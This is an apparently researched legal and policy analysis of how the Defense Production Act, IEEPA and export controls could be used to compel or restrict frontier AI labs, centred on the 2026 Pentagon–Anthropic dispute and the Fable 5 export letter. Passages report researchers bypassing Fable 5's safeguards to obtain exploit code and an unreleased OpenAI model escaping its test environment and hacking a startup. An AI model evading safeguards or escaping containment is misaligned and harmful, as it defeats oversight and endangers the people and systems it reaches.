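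3. Refusal. A company that cannot deliver by the requested date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. Section 700.13(c) also lets it refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or if it doesn't supply the item or perform the service. It can refuse to sell something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which might matter to labs that keep their strongest models in-house. But the Commerce Department can override these grounds for refusal, so a company can't fully rely on them.

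4. Performance. The company reschedules other work so that the rated order is on time. It passes the rating on to its own suppliers for anything it needs to fill the order, so the government's priority could reach the cloud company that rents chips to a lab. It may not charge the government more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order.

5. Penalties. Willful disobedience is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously.

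Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, all of them busy, with 60,000 serving commercial customers and 40,000 training its next model. If the Pentagon places a DO order for a service that the developer already sells, on the usual terms, and the work will occupy 12,000 chips for 100 days, the developer has no good ground to refuse.

If the developer takes all 12,000 chips from the commercial side, its customers are left with 48,000, a cut of 20%. Over 100 days they lose 1.2 million chip-days of computing. Large jobs are delayed, and people using the model live find it slower or can't get access. To avoid this, the developer could take the chips from training instead, but the next model would then arrive 30 days late, because 1.2 million chip-days is 30 days' work for 40,000 chips. The act protects a company from damages when it breaks other contracts in order to comply, so customers would have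 little legal recourse, though they could move to a competitor.

With allocation, the government would not have to be the customer. Officials might tell the same developer to reserve 70,000 chips for approved defense contractors and leave the other 30,000 for commercial customers and the training team to share. That would be far more disruptive than the rated order, and a court would look at it much more closely.

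### Financial help under Title III

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, promises to purchase, and subsidies. A company can turn the money down, so the government can't use Title III to compel anyone. But it could attach conditions to a loan or purchase agreement, which could give it influence over a developer that needed financing for data centers or electricity.

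Funding for the act has grown quickly. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations since fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone, including large sums for chemicals, minerals and missiles. In October 2026 Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

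A president generally has to determine that certain conditions exist before using Title III. Purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for a single industrial shortfall also need an act of Congress. A frontier data center costs far more than that, so a president could not finance a national AI project this way without Congress's approval. The government can also buy shares with DPA money, but that raises questions about ownership more than compulsion.

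### Reporting, vetting and Title VII

Title VII is the only part of the act that a president has formally used on AI developers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies training the most powerful models to report on their training runs, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The initial threshold for most models was 10^26 computing operations in training. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release models.

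Republicans called even that overreach, and a Mercatus Center brief argued that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible shortages and production crises, while Biden was using it to regulate a technology. Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Rozenshtein thinks the episode makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that the act doesn't cover AI at all. It doesn't help the government much with Title I, because a duty to report is so different from a duty to do the Pentagon's work.

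By May 2026 the Trump administration was considering going beyond reports to a review system that would give the government first access to new models with strong hacking abilities. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) found no clear basis in the act for making such reviews compulsory. Title I covers contracts connected to national defense, and Title III covers incentives. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help officials administer the rest of the act. Officials normally use its information power to take testimony and inspect a company's books, records and property to find weak points in defense supply chains. A general duty to hand over each new model for testing, even if it is unrelated to a particular defense program, does not fit neatly under any of these titles.

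The government could reply that a model is a company's property and that testing it is arguably a way of inspecting it. A rule limited to models that could break into weapons factories' networks would have a closer connection to the defense industry than a rule covering every new chatbot. But a power to inspect does not include a power to delay a release until the inspectors finish, which is the main thing a review system would need. Placing a rated order for the unreleased model wouldn't easily solve this either, because the developer could answer that it does not yet supply the product.

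Ball and Frazier recommended voluntary testing through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the leading labs already allowed to test their models. They thought labs would agree to two or three weeks of tests before a release, partly to avoid blame for a wave of cyberattacks. Trump chose a voluntary system in June. AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he worried a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead.

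Title VII also lets companies make voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law. Trump began that process for munitions makers in June 2026 by finding that conditions might pose a direct threat to national defense, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). A similar finding for AI could let rival labs cooperate on security, or possibly on slowing a dangerous line of development, but it would not force any of them to take part.

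### Could the Pentagon demand Claude without Anthropic's limits?

The Pentagon wanted to remove the contract terms behind Anthropic's two red lines, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat of February 24, 2026 was about those terms. Based on the reporting at the time, Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I.

The legal answer depends on what Hegseth wanted. He more likely wanted Claude, Anthropic's model, with the same weights but without the contractual limits. A more extreme demand would have been for Anthropic to train a new version without the built-in refusals.

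Both demands raise the question of whether the act can make a company supply something it doesn't already sell. Baker notes that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. He argues that the text doesn't grant this power, and that if Congress wanted it, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulation partly supports Baker, because it normally lets a company refuse to supply an item it doesn't sell.

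The major questions doctrine also favors a narrow reading, though perhaps less strongly than in the tariff case. Congress clearly meant the DPA to let presidents give orders to private industry, whereas the emergency statute behind the tariffs did not mention tariffs. A court might therefore accept that the act allows compulsion but still require clearer language before letting officials design a company's products.

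So much depends on whether Claude without the contractual limits is an existing product or a new one. The government would argue that the model and its abilities are the same and only the contract has changed. Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them.

The government's argument is weak if it relies on priority alone. Priority puts the Pentagon's order ahead of other customers' orders, and the regulation generally entitles the Pentagon to the terms that comparable customers get. If every comparable customer accepts the usage policy, a buyer who rejects it is refusing the company's regular terms of sale, and the company may normally turn the order down. The Commerce Department could order Anthropic to accept anyway. Anthropic would then argue that the department was using an exception in its own regulation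 to claim a power that Congress never gave it.

Allocation gives the government a better argument, because the statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Officials could argue that removing the usage policy is one of those conditions. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favors the government. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analyzed how the act applies to AI, as saying that neither side has "a slam dunk".

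How a developer has done business could matter more than the general theory. A lab that had already sold an unrestricted version to one agency would find it very hard to tell another that no such product existed. That claim would be much more convincing from a lab that had applied the same two bans to every customer since its first defense contract. A developer that quietly makes an exception for a favored customer might therefore be giving up its best defense against a later order.

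Winning this argument might not get the Pentagon everything it wanted. Even with the contractual ban gone, Claude might still refuse a surveillance task because of its training. Officials would then have to make the more extreme demand.

### Could it demand a retrained Claude?

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Anthropic would have to choose new training data, run the training, test the result and presumably maintain it, to remove behavior it had deliberately trained into the model.

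The act's text gives the government some support, because its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and officials could argue that retraining a model qualifies. If that argument succeeded, the ban on ordering a company to supply unfamiliar products would matter much less for advanced technology, because nearly any engineering project could count as a development service. A court might well use the major questions doctrine to reject the argument, since it draws such a large consequence from a definition.

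The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, reasoning that it was asking the court for a power that Congress had chosen not to grant.

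Rozenshtein points out that the government would be in a stronger position against Anthropic than it was against Apple. The All Writs Act fills gaps in court procedure and gives no general power to make companies produce things, while the DPA expressly allows some compulsion. But Apple was fighting an order to build a tool that would weaken its own product's security, and an order to remove a model's safeguards would also make a company weaken its own product. A judge could accept that the DPA lets the Pentagon buy what a company makes, but not that it lets the Pentagon order the company to undo its own design.

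Anthropic could also make a First Amendment argument, which is worth making but would be unwise to depend on. If decisions about training are editorial choices, an order to remove a model's objections to mass surveillance would force the company to express values that it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression. Several justices doubted how far that principle goes, and scholars disagree about whether it covers training an AI model. The government would also reply that it was buying a military tool whose private output nobody would mistake for Anthropic's opinions.

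The government probably has a reasonable chance of getting the existing model on new conditions, but a poor chance of forcing the developer to provide a retrained one. If it did win the retraining case, it would then have to deal with the resignations and delays that jhallard described.

### How an untested power works as a threat

If the threat alone could change Anthropic's behavior, Hegseth didn't need to win in court. Baker had earlier said of the act that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". A company facing an order would have to weigh its uncertain chance of winning in court against the risk of criminal penalties, an expensive dispute with the government, and worried customers and investors. Bullock expected the company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within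 days.

That quick access to a court limits the threat. An official who issues a legally weak order may lose, and every other company would then learn how little the act allows. Until someone issues the order, the extent of the power stays uncertain and officials can keep threatening to use it. This gives the government a reason to threaten more often than it acts.

In February the administration also damaged its own case by taking two positions that are difficult to reconcile. Hegseth was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" while threatening to invoke a law on the premise that the company's technology was essential to national defense. The threat also failed to win Anthropic's agreement. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported that on the day of Hegseth's deadline, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's tools. Other leading labs had reportedly already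 accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so their agreement is not good evidence that the threat worked on them.

In November 2026, Pentagon leaders weighed using the act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to a Washington Post report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The act gives a president no power to choose a private company's managers, but an administration official told the Washington Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects. A Pentagon official denied that anyone had made such a proposal. Huang got his job back after Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened personally, so it would be hard to credit the act with his return even if the report is right.

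The reported plan suggests a more credible way to threaten an AI developer than the one Hegseth chose. Officials could place a large rated order for the developer's ordinary model on ordinary terms. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips would have little basis for refusing, and filling the order might make it lose a month of training or annoy a fifth of its customers. The routine priority power could therefore be more useful as leverage than the broad powers that lawyers argue about. The government would still face some legal risk, since a judge might ask why the Pentagon suddenly needed so much computing time, and evidence that officials wanted to punish the company would help its case.

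### Where the act stands in December 2026

According to Phillips, Trump said in September 2026 that the federal government could already deal with threats from AI by using the DPA and existing national security laws. Whether the DPA would be enough depends on the threat. Title I would be well suited to getting more computing power for the military if it ran short. The act would be much less useful for stopping a private lab from releasing a dangerous model, because nothing in its three remaining titles plainly lets officials forbid a release. The president could try to use the allocation power, perhaps by reserving the model for defense users. But that would mean using a power to distribute scarce goods to withhold a product from the public, and the government would have to defend it in court while the lab waited to release.

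The act's Title I powers to compel companies are also close to expiring. They lapse on December 11, 2026, along with most of the act, though a few provisions are permanent. The act's 2018 reauthorization ran until September 30, 2025, and a funding law that November extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump signed that bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

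A longer renewal has support in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the act to September 2031 and make several changes that matter to AI developers:

- Officials could use Title I only to address a national emergency that the president has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.
- An order would have to be "necessary" for national defense, where the present wording is "necessary or appropriate".
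- Control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market could last no more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days.
- The maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- Agencies could waive or revise the relevant regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies.

The emergency condition might not limit the president much in practice, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and usually have dozens in force. The waiver could matter more. A company's grounds for refusing a rated order come from a regulation, and if AI counts as a critical technology, an agency might try to waive those grounds in a dispute like the one Anthropic had. The bill would therefore narrow the president's power in some ways but might also weaken a lab's defenses.

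The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 and reported it in April 2026. In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, also offered its text as an addition to a larger bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). By mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. A separate proposal would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee of officials that coordinates use of the act. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8053 (119th)* (2026) lists that proposal as still in committee. The subcommittee might give officials better advice about AI, but it would not by itself settle whether they can demand a retrained model.

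Another short extension is the most likely outcome. As of November 30, Congress still had to pass a new funding measure before December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the White House had suggested March 31 as the next deadline, while some Democrats preferred February. Funding the government would not automatically extend the DPA. The September law needed a separate section to do that, and the next one will too.

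## Can emergency powers and export controls shut a model off?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide within hours, using a letter that restricted only foreigners. No court has ruled on whether the letter was lawful, and there are good reasons to doubt that it was.

The Defense Production Act doesn't plainly let officials forbid a release, so a president who wants a model offline would look mainly to two other laws. IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers act, covers dealings with foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control which technology goes abroad, even without an emergency. Both laws depend on a foreign connection, which frontier labs have through their foreign customers, investors and researchers.

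### How IEEPA works

A president uses IEEPA in three steps.

1. Declare an emergency. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad.
2. Choose the transactions. The president issues an executive order describing the dealings that the government will restrict, and usually leaves the details to the Treasury or the Commerce Department.
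3. Act on the foreign interest. Officials can then block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. They can license exceptions, and willful violations are a crime.

Declaring the emergency is easy, and the president can renew it every year. Congress can end it by passing a law, but the president can veto that law.

The requirement of a foreign threat is a more serious limit. Chinese spies stealing model weights would easily qualify. An American lab's plan to release a dangerous model to Americans would be much harder to describe as a foreign threat, though officials could say that foreign hackers would use the model too.

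### What IEEPA could do to an American lab

The government could cut off foreign customers most easily. A German company that pays for Claude has an interest in its contract with Anthropic, so the government could forbid Anthropic to fulfill it. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

The government could also freeze a foreign fund's shares in a lab or forbid the fund to buy more. It is far less clear that a fund's 3% stake would give the president power over the lab's own models. Officials would point out that IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest". But a shareholder owns part of a company, not its software or chips. Nearly every large American company has some foreign shareholders, so if a small stake were enough, a president could use the act to control most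 of these companies in any declared emergency. Courts would probably want clearer words from Congress before accepting that.

A ban on dealings with citizens of a particular country could force a lab to suspend some of its foreign researchers, but their American colleagues could keep working.

IEEPA's power to "direct and compel" applies to the same foreign interests. Officials could probably use it to make a lab cancel a foreign customer's contract, but they would struggle to make a lab train a model for the Pentagon. The act doesn't allow nationalization either. It lets the government take ownership only of foreigners' property, and only when the country is in armed hostilities or under attack.

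Congress also exempted "informational materials", such as books, films and news, from IEEPA. In 2020 President Trump tried to use the act to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and federal judges blocked the restrictions partly because of this exemption. A lab could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. The Treasury would probably reply that its sanctions rules exempt only materials that already exist, while a model writes its answer after the customer asks. Nobody knows which argument a court would accept.

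In 2019, Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. The emergency is still in effect, and the president could try to use it against a model with strong hacking abilities. Harvard Law Review considers IEEPA a weaker basis than export controls for the June 2026 restrictions, partly because the 2019 order was designed for technology coming into the country. Under the order, agencies are also supposed to identify particular foreign adversaries, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on all foreigners.

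### The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the power the act grants to "regulate" importation. A lower court had already rejected that argument as applied to tariffs it called "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration".

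Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, he reasoned that a power to regulate imports does not necessarily include a power to tax them, and that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. Within the six-justice majority, Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson relied only on the statute's text. Justices Thomas and Alito joined Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, according to the National Agricultural Law Center.

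The ruling would give a lab a strong defense if a president used IEEPA to charge a fee whenever a foreigner used an American model. It would help less against a ban on foreign use, because the act explicitly includes the word "prohibit". The three justices who relied on the plain text might find a ban easier to accept than a tariff, and the three dissenters already read the act more broadly than the majority did. A lab would do better to rely on the foreign-interest requirement and the exemption for informational materials.

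### Section 706 of the Communications Act

People sometimes call section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 an internet kill switch. In a war or a threat of war, it lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" or put it under government control, with compensation for the owner. A separate power over radio also applies in other national emergencies.

Officials could argue that a data center is a wire communication facility under Section 706 of the Communications Act because it sends a model's answers over cables. But Congress wrote the section for telephone and telegraph networks, and a model is software running on computers at one end of a network. Ball and Frazier dismissed both this act and IEEPA as a basis for compulsory review of new models, because courts would be unlikely to accept such stretched readings. Section 706 might be more useful in an actual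 war, when the president could have a data center's connections cut, though this would also cut off everything else the data center was running.

### How export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the 2018 act. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, including many civilian items with military uses. An exporter normally checks whether an item is on the control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Depending on the answers, the exporter may need a license, and the government can stop the sale by refusing one.

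Export controls can apply inside the United States. If a lab in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the regulations treat that as an export to Canada, called a deemed export. The rule covers technology and source code, and it doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

BIS can also act without changing the control list. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says officials have used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

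Few people need to agree before BIS sends such a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler confirmed the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

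On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organizations for defending software against hackers.

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little reason to give a warning that could lead to the new product being withdrawn.

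The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the weakness made a cyber weapon usable. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

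Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. He required the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to it anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried.

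He cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Congress tied those controls to technologies that an interagency process has identified. A challenger could therefore ask when anyone had put Fable 5 through such a process.
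- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support for that worry. But it knew of no precedent for using the section against every foreigner in every country.

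Anthropic cut off Americans too, which Lutnick had not told it to do, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A credit card or an internet address can suggest where someone is, but neither shows whether a person in Chicago is American or Canadian. Many people also use Claude through another company's software, and Anthropic may not know who they are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee could be using a restricted model through an ordinary sales or coding tool.

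Anthropic's older models stayed available. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and with no remedy under their contracts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

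### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick first relaxed the rules for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. In a letter on June 26, he allowed a list of trusted partners to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off. Although Mythos 5 was less protected, officials knew exactly which organizations would be using it.

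The government withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, eighteen days after the first letter, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says that it stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also made four commitments to the government:

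- to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models;
- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and share the fixes for testing;
- to provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research and government tests;
- to work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

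Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. But The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the license requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. If so, officials used an export restriction to obtain early access and computing power that export law probably doesn't let them demand. The commitments may be hard to enforce in court, but BIS can reimpose the license requirement by sending another letter.

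It is also uncertain how much safer the public became. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, but the government has published no analysis that contradicts its account. Kessler told Congress that officials had made their own assessment of the risk and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

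### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a program. The model runs in a data center in the United States and sends back an answer, but the engineer never receives the weights. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on which part of this exchange the law controls.

| What the government might control | Whom the control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
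|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who ask for dangerous information | Officials must connect the answers to a controlled item |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user and foreign employee | Officials must treat using a model as receiving its technology |

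Export controls are easiest for the government to justify for model weights, because sending a copy abroad looks like an ordinary export of technology. But a rule limited to the weights would have left Fable 5 online, and Lutnick's letter covered much more than the weights.

Rozenshtein suggests an argument based on the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use other items they cover, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the explanation might be controlled technology, and sending it to the user would plainly count as releasing it. The argument seems fairly strong for a detailed and dangerous answer, but very weak for a summary of a novel or help with a spreadsheet.

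To justify a complete ban, the government would have to say that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the two. Rozenshtein notes that this turns the legal question into a factual dispute about how well the safeguards worked. The government would also have to explain why Lutnick restricted the models and never mentioned individual answers. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick did not identify which controlled items the models were supposedly necessary for.

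Officials could also point to distillation, in which a rival lab sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough access might transfer much of what makes the model valuable, even though the weights never move. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dispute because it has repeatedly accused Chinese labs such as DeepSeek of distillation.

Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source. Yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, so the possibility of extracting something valuable has not been enough to trigger it. If a foreign employee can copy and study a program's object code without triggering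 the rule, it is hard to see why a few answers from a model should count as a release of the model.

The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For the engineer in Toronto, Anthropic would rely more on how the government treats cloud services. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a customer use software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

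BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing yet. This weakens the argument from dangerous answers. When Anthropic opens an account for a customer in Toronto, the customer might ask for something the regulations cover, but the answer does not exist until the customer asks.

Congress seems to have assumed that current law doesn't cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The government could say that the bill only clarifies an existing power, but it would have to explain why its own published opinions indicated otherwise for more than a decade.

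The government has a good case for controlling the weights and a reasonable one for controlling some answers. Its case for banning all foreign use is weak under the regulations as they stood in June 2026. That case might have been stronger if BIS had first withdrawn its old opinions and published a rule covering remote use of models with particular hacking abilities. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could still publish technical criteria, so developers would know in advance which models worry the government.

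### Legion LegalTech goes to court

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026. The American legal-technology company, which has employees in Canada, said that Fable 5 was integral to building and running its product and that it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

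Legion argued that the order exceeded both the export control statute and IEEPA, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. These arguments reflect how Congress limited challenges to export controls. The 2018 act exempts the department's decisions from the general law that lets people sue over unreasonable agency action, so a challenger does better to argue that officials had no power to act or that they violated the Constitution.

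The court never decided any of this, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Diana Shutzer, a Spencer Fane lawyer who represented Legion, complained that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

Anthropic had a stronger claim of harm but chose to negotiate. That was probably sensible, since a lawsuit could have kept its best models offline for longer and angered the officials who could release them. But if developers always negotiate and customers drop their cases once service returns, the government can keep using a doubtful power without having to defend it in court.

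### What happened to the power after June

Officials treated the episode as a warning to other labs. Representative Ami Bera of California asked Kessler in July whether the government could make the next lab cooperate with its supposedly voluntary model tests. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that refuses a voluntary test may therefore expect an export restriction, even without a direct threat.

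Members of both parties were uneasy about this. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

Later that month Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that the proposal followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a startup. Export controls would be poorly suited to such an emergency, because a model attacking an American company from an American data center is dangerous whether or not foreigners can use it.

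The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a different approach to remote use in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required licenses for sending advanced chips to data centers that would supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold works out at about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a lab needs to train a frontier model. The rule limits what a data center may offer its customers by controlling the chips sent there, so it doesn't need to treat each customer's computing session as an export.

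The same rule formally removed a Biden-era entry for model weights from the control list, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Trump administration had never enforced that entry. The result is strange, because the list no longer includes weights, the part of a model that export law fits best, yet the government has already used a letter to stop people from merely asking a model questions. The Anthropic letter appears to be the only public one of its kind, but BIS sends these letters privately, so another lab might have received one and complied without telling anyone.

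### What a restriction can and cannot do

A ban on foreign use shut off Fable 5 in the United States only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. Labs now have a reason to build reliable nationality checks. If they do, another ban might leave American users online, and a president who wanted to shut a model off at home would need a different law. The checks would also make a ban on foreign use politically easier to issue, because fewer American voters and businesses would notice it.

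Neither export controls nor IEEPA would stop a lab from training a stronger model with American staff. But many people who work on frontier models are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on sharing a model with them could exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

A restriction on one company's model also loses much of its security value if adversaries have a good substitute. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest American models with their safeguards turned off. The American models had a substantial lead, but China already had a model that could sometimes complete the attack.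 A government letter cannot recall copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them.

A power to forbid is most useful to a government that wants something built when the company is willing to build it. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards within about two weeks because it wanted Fable 5 back on sale and had no objection in principle to a better filter. If officials had demanded a version of Claude for mass surveillance, the company could have left Fable 5 offline and kept selling its older models. It would have lost customers and money, perhaps enough to make it give in. Unless it gave in, the government would not have had the model it wanted, and the June 12 letter did not require anyone at Anthropic to build one.

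## What did the 2025 defense contracts and federal science programs give the government?

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that gave it access to their models, some of their engineers' time and briefings on where the companies thought the technology was going. It committed very little money and gained little say over what the companies built for anyone else.

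### Four agreements with the same ceiling

OpenAI received the first award on June 16, 2025. Its announcement described mostly office work: improving health care for service members and their families, examining data on military programs and purchases, and defending against cyberattacks. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon's description also covered frontline warfighting. Anthropic, Google and xAI received awards on July 14, and the CDAO set a $200 million ceiling for each of the four companies.

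The defense contracts were prototype other transaction agreements, which The Decoder describes as a flexible approach outside standard federal procurement rules. If a prototype succeeds, federal law can let the Pentagon award a production contract without a new competition, so the companies were also working toward larger sales.

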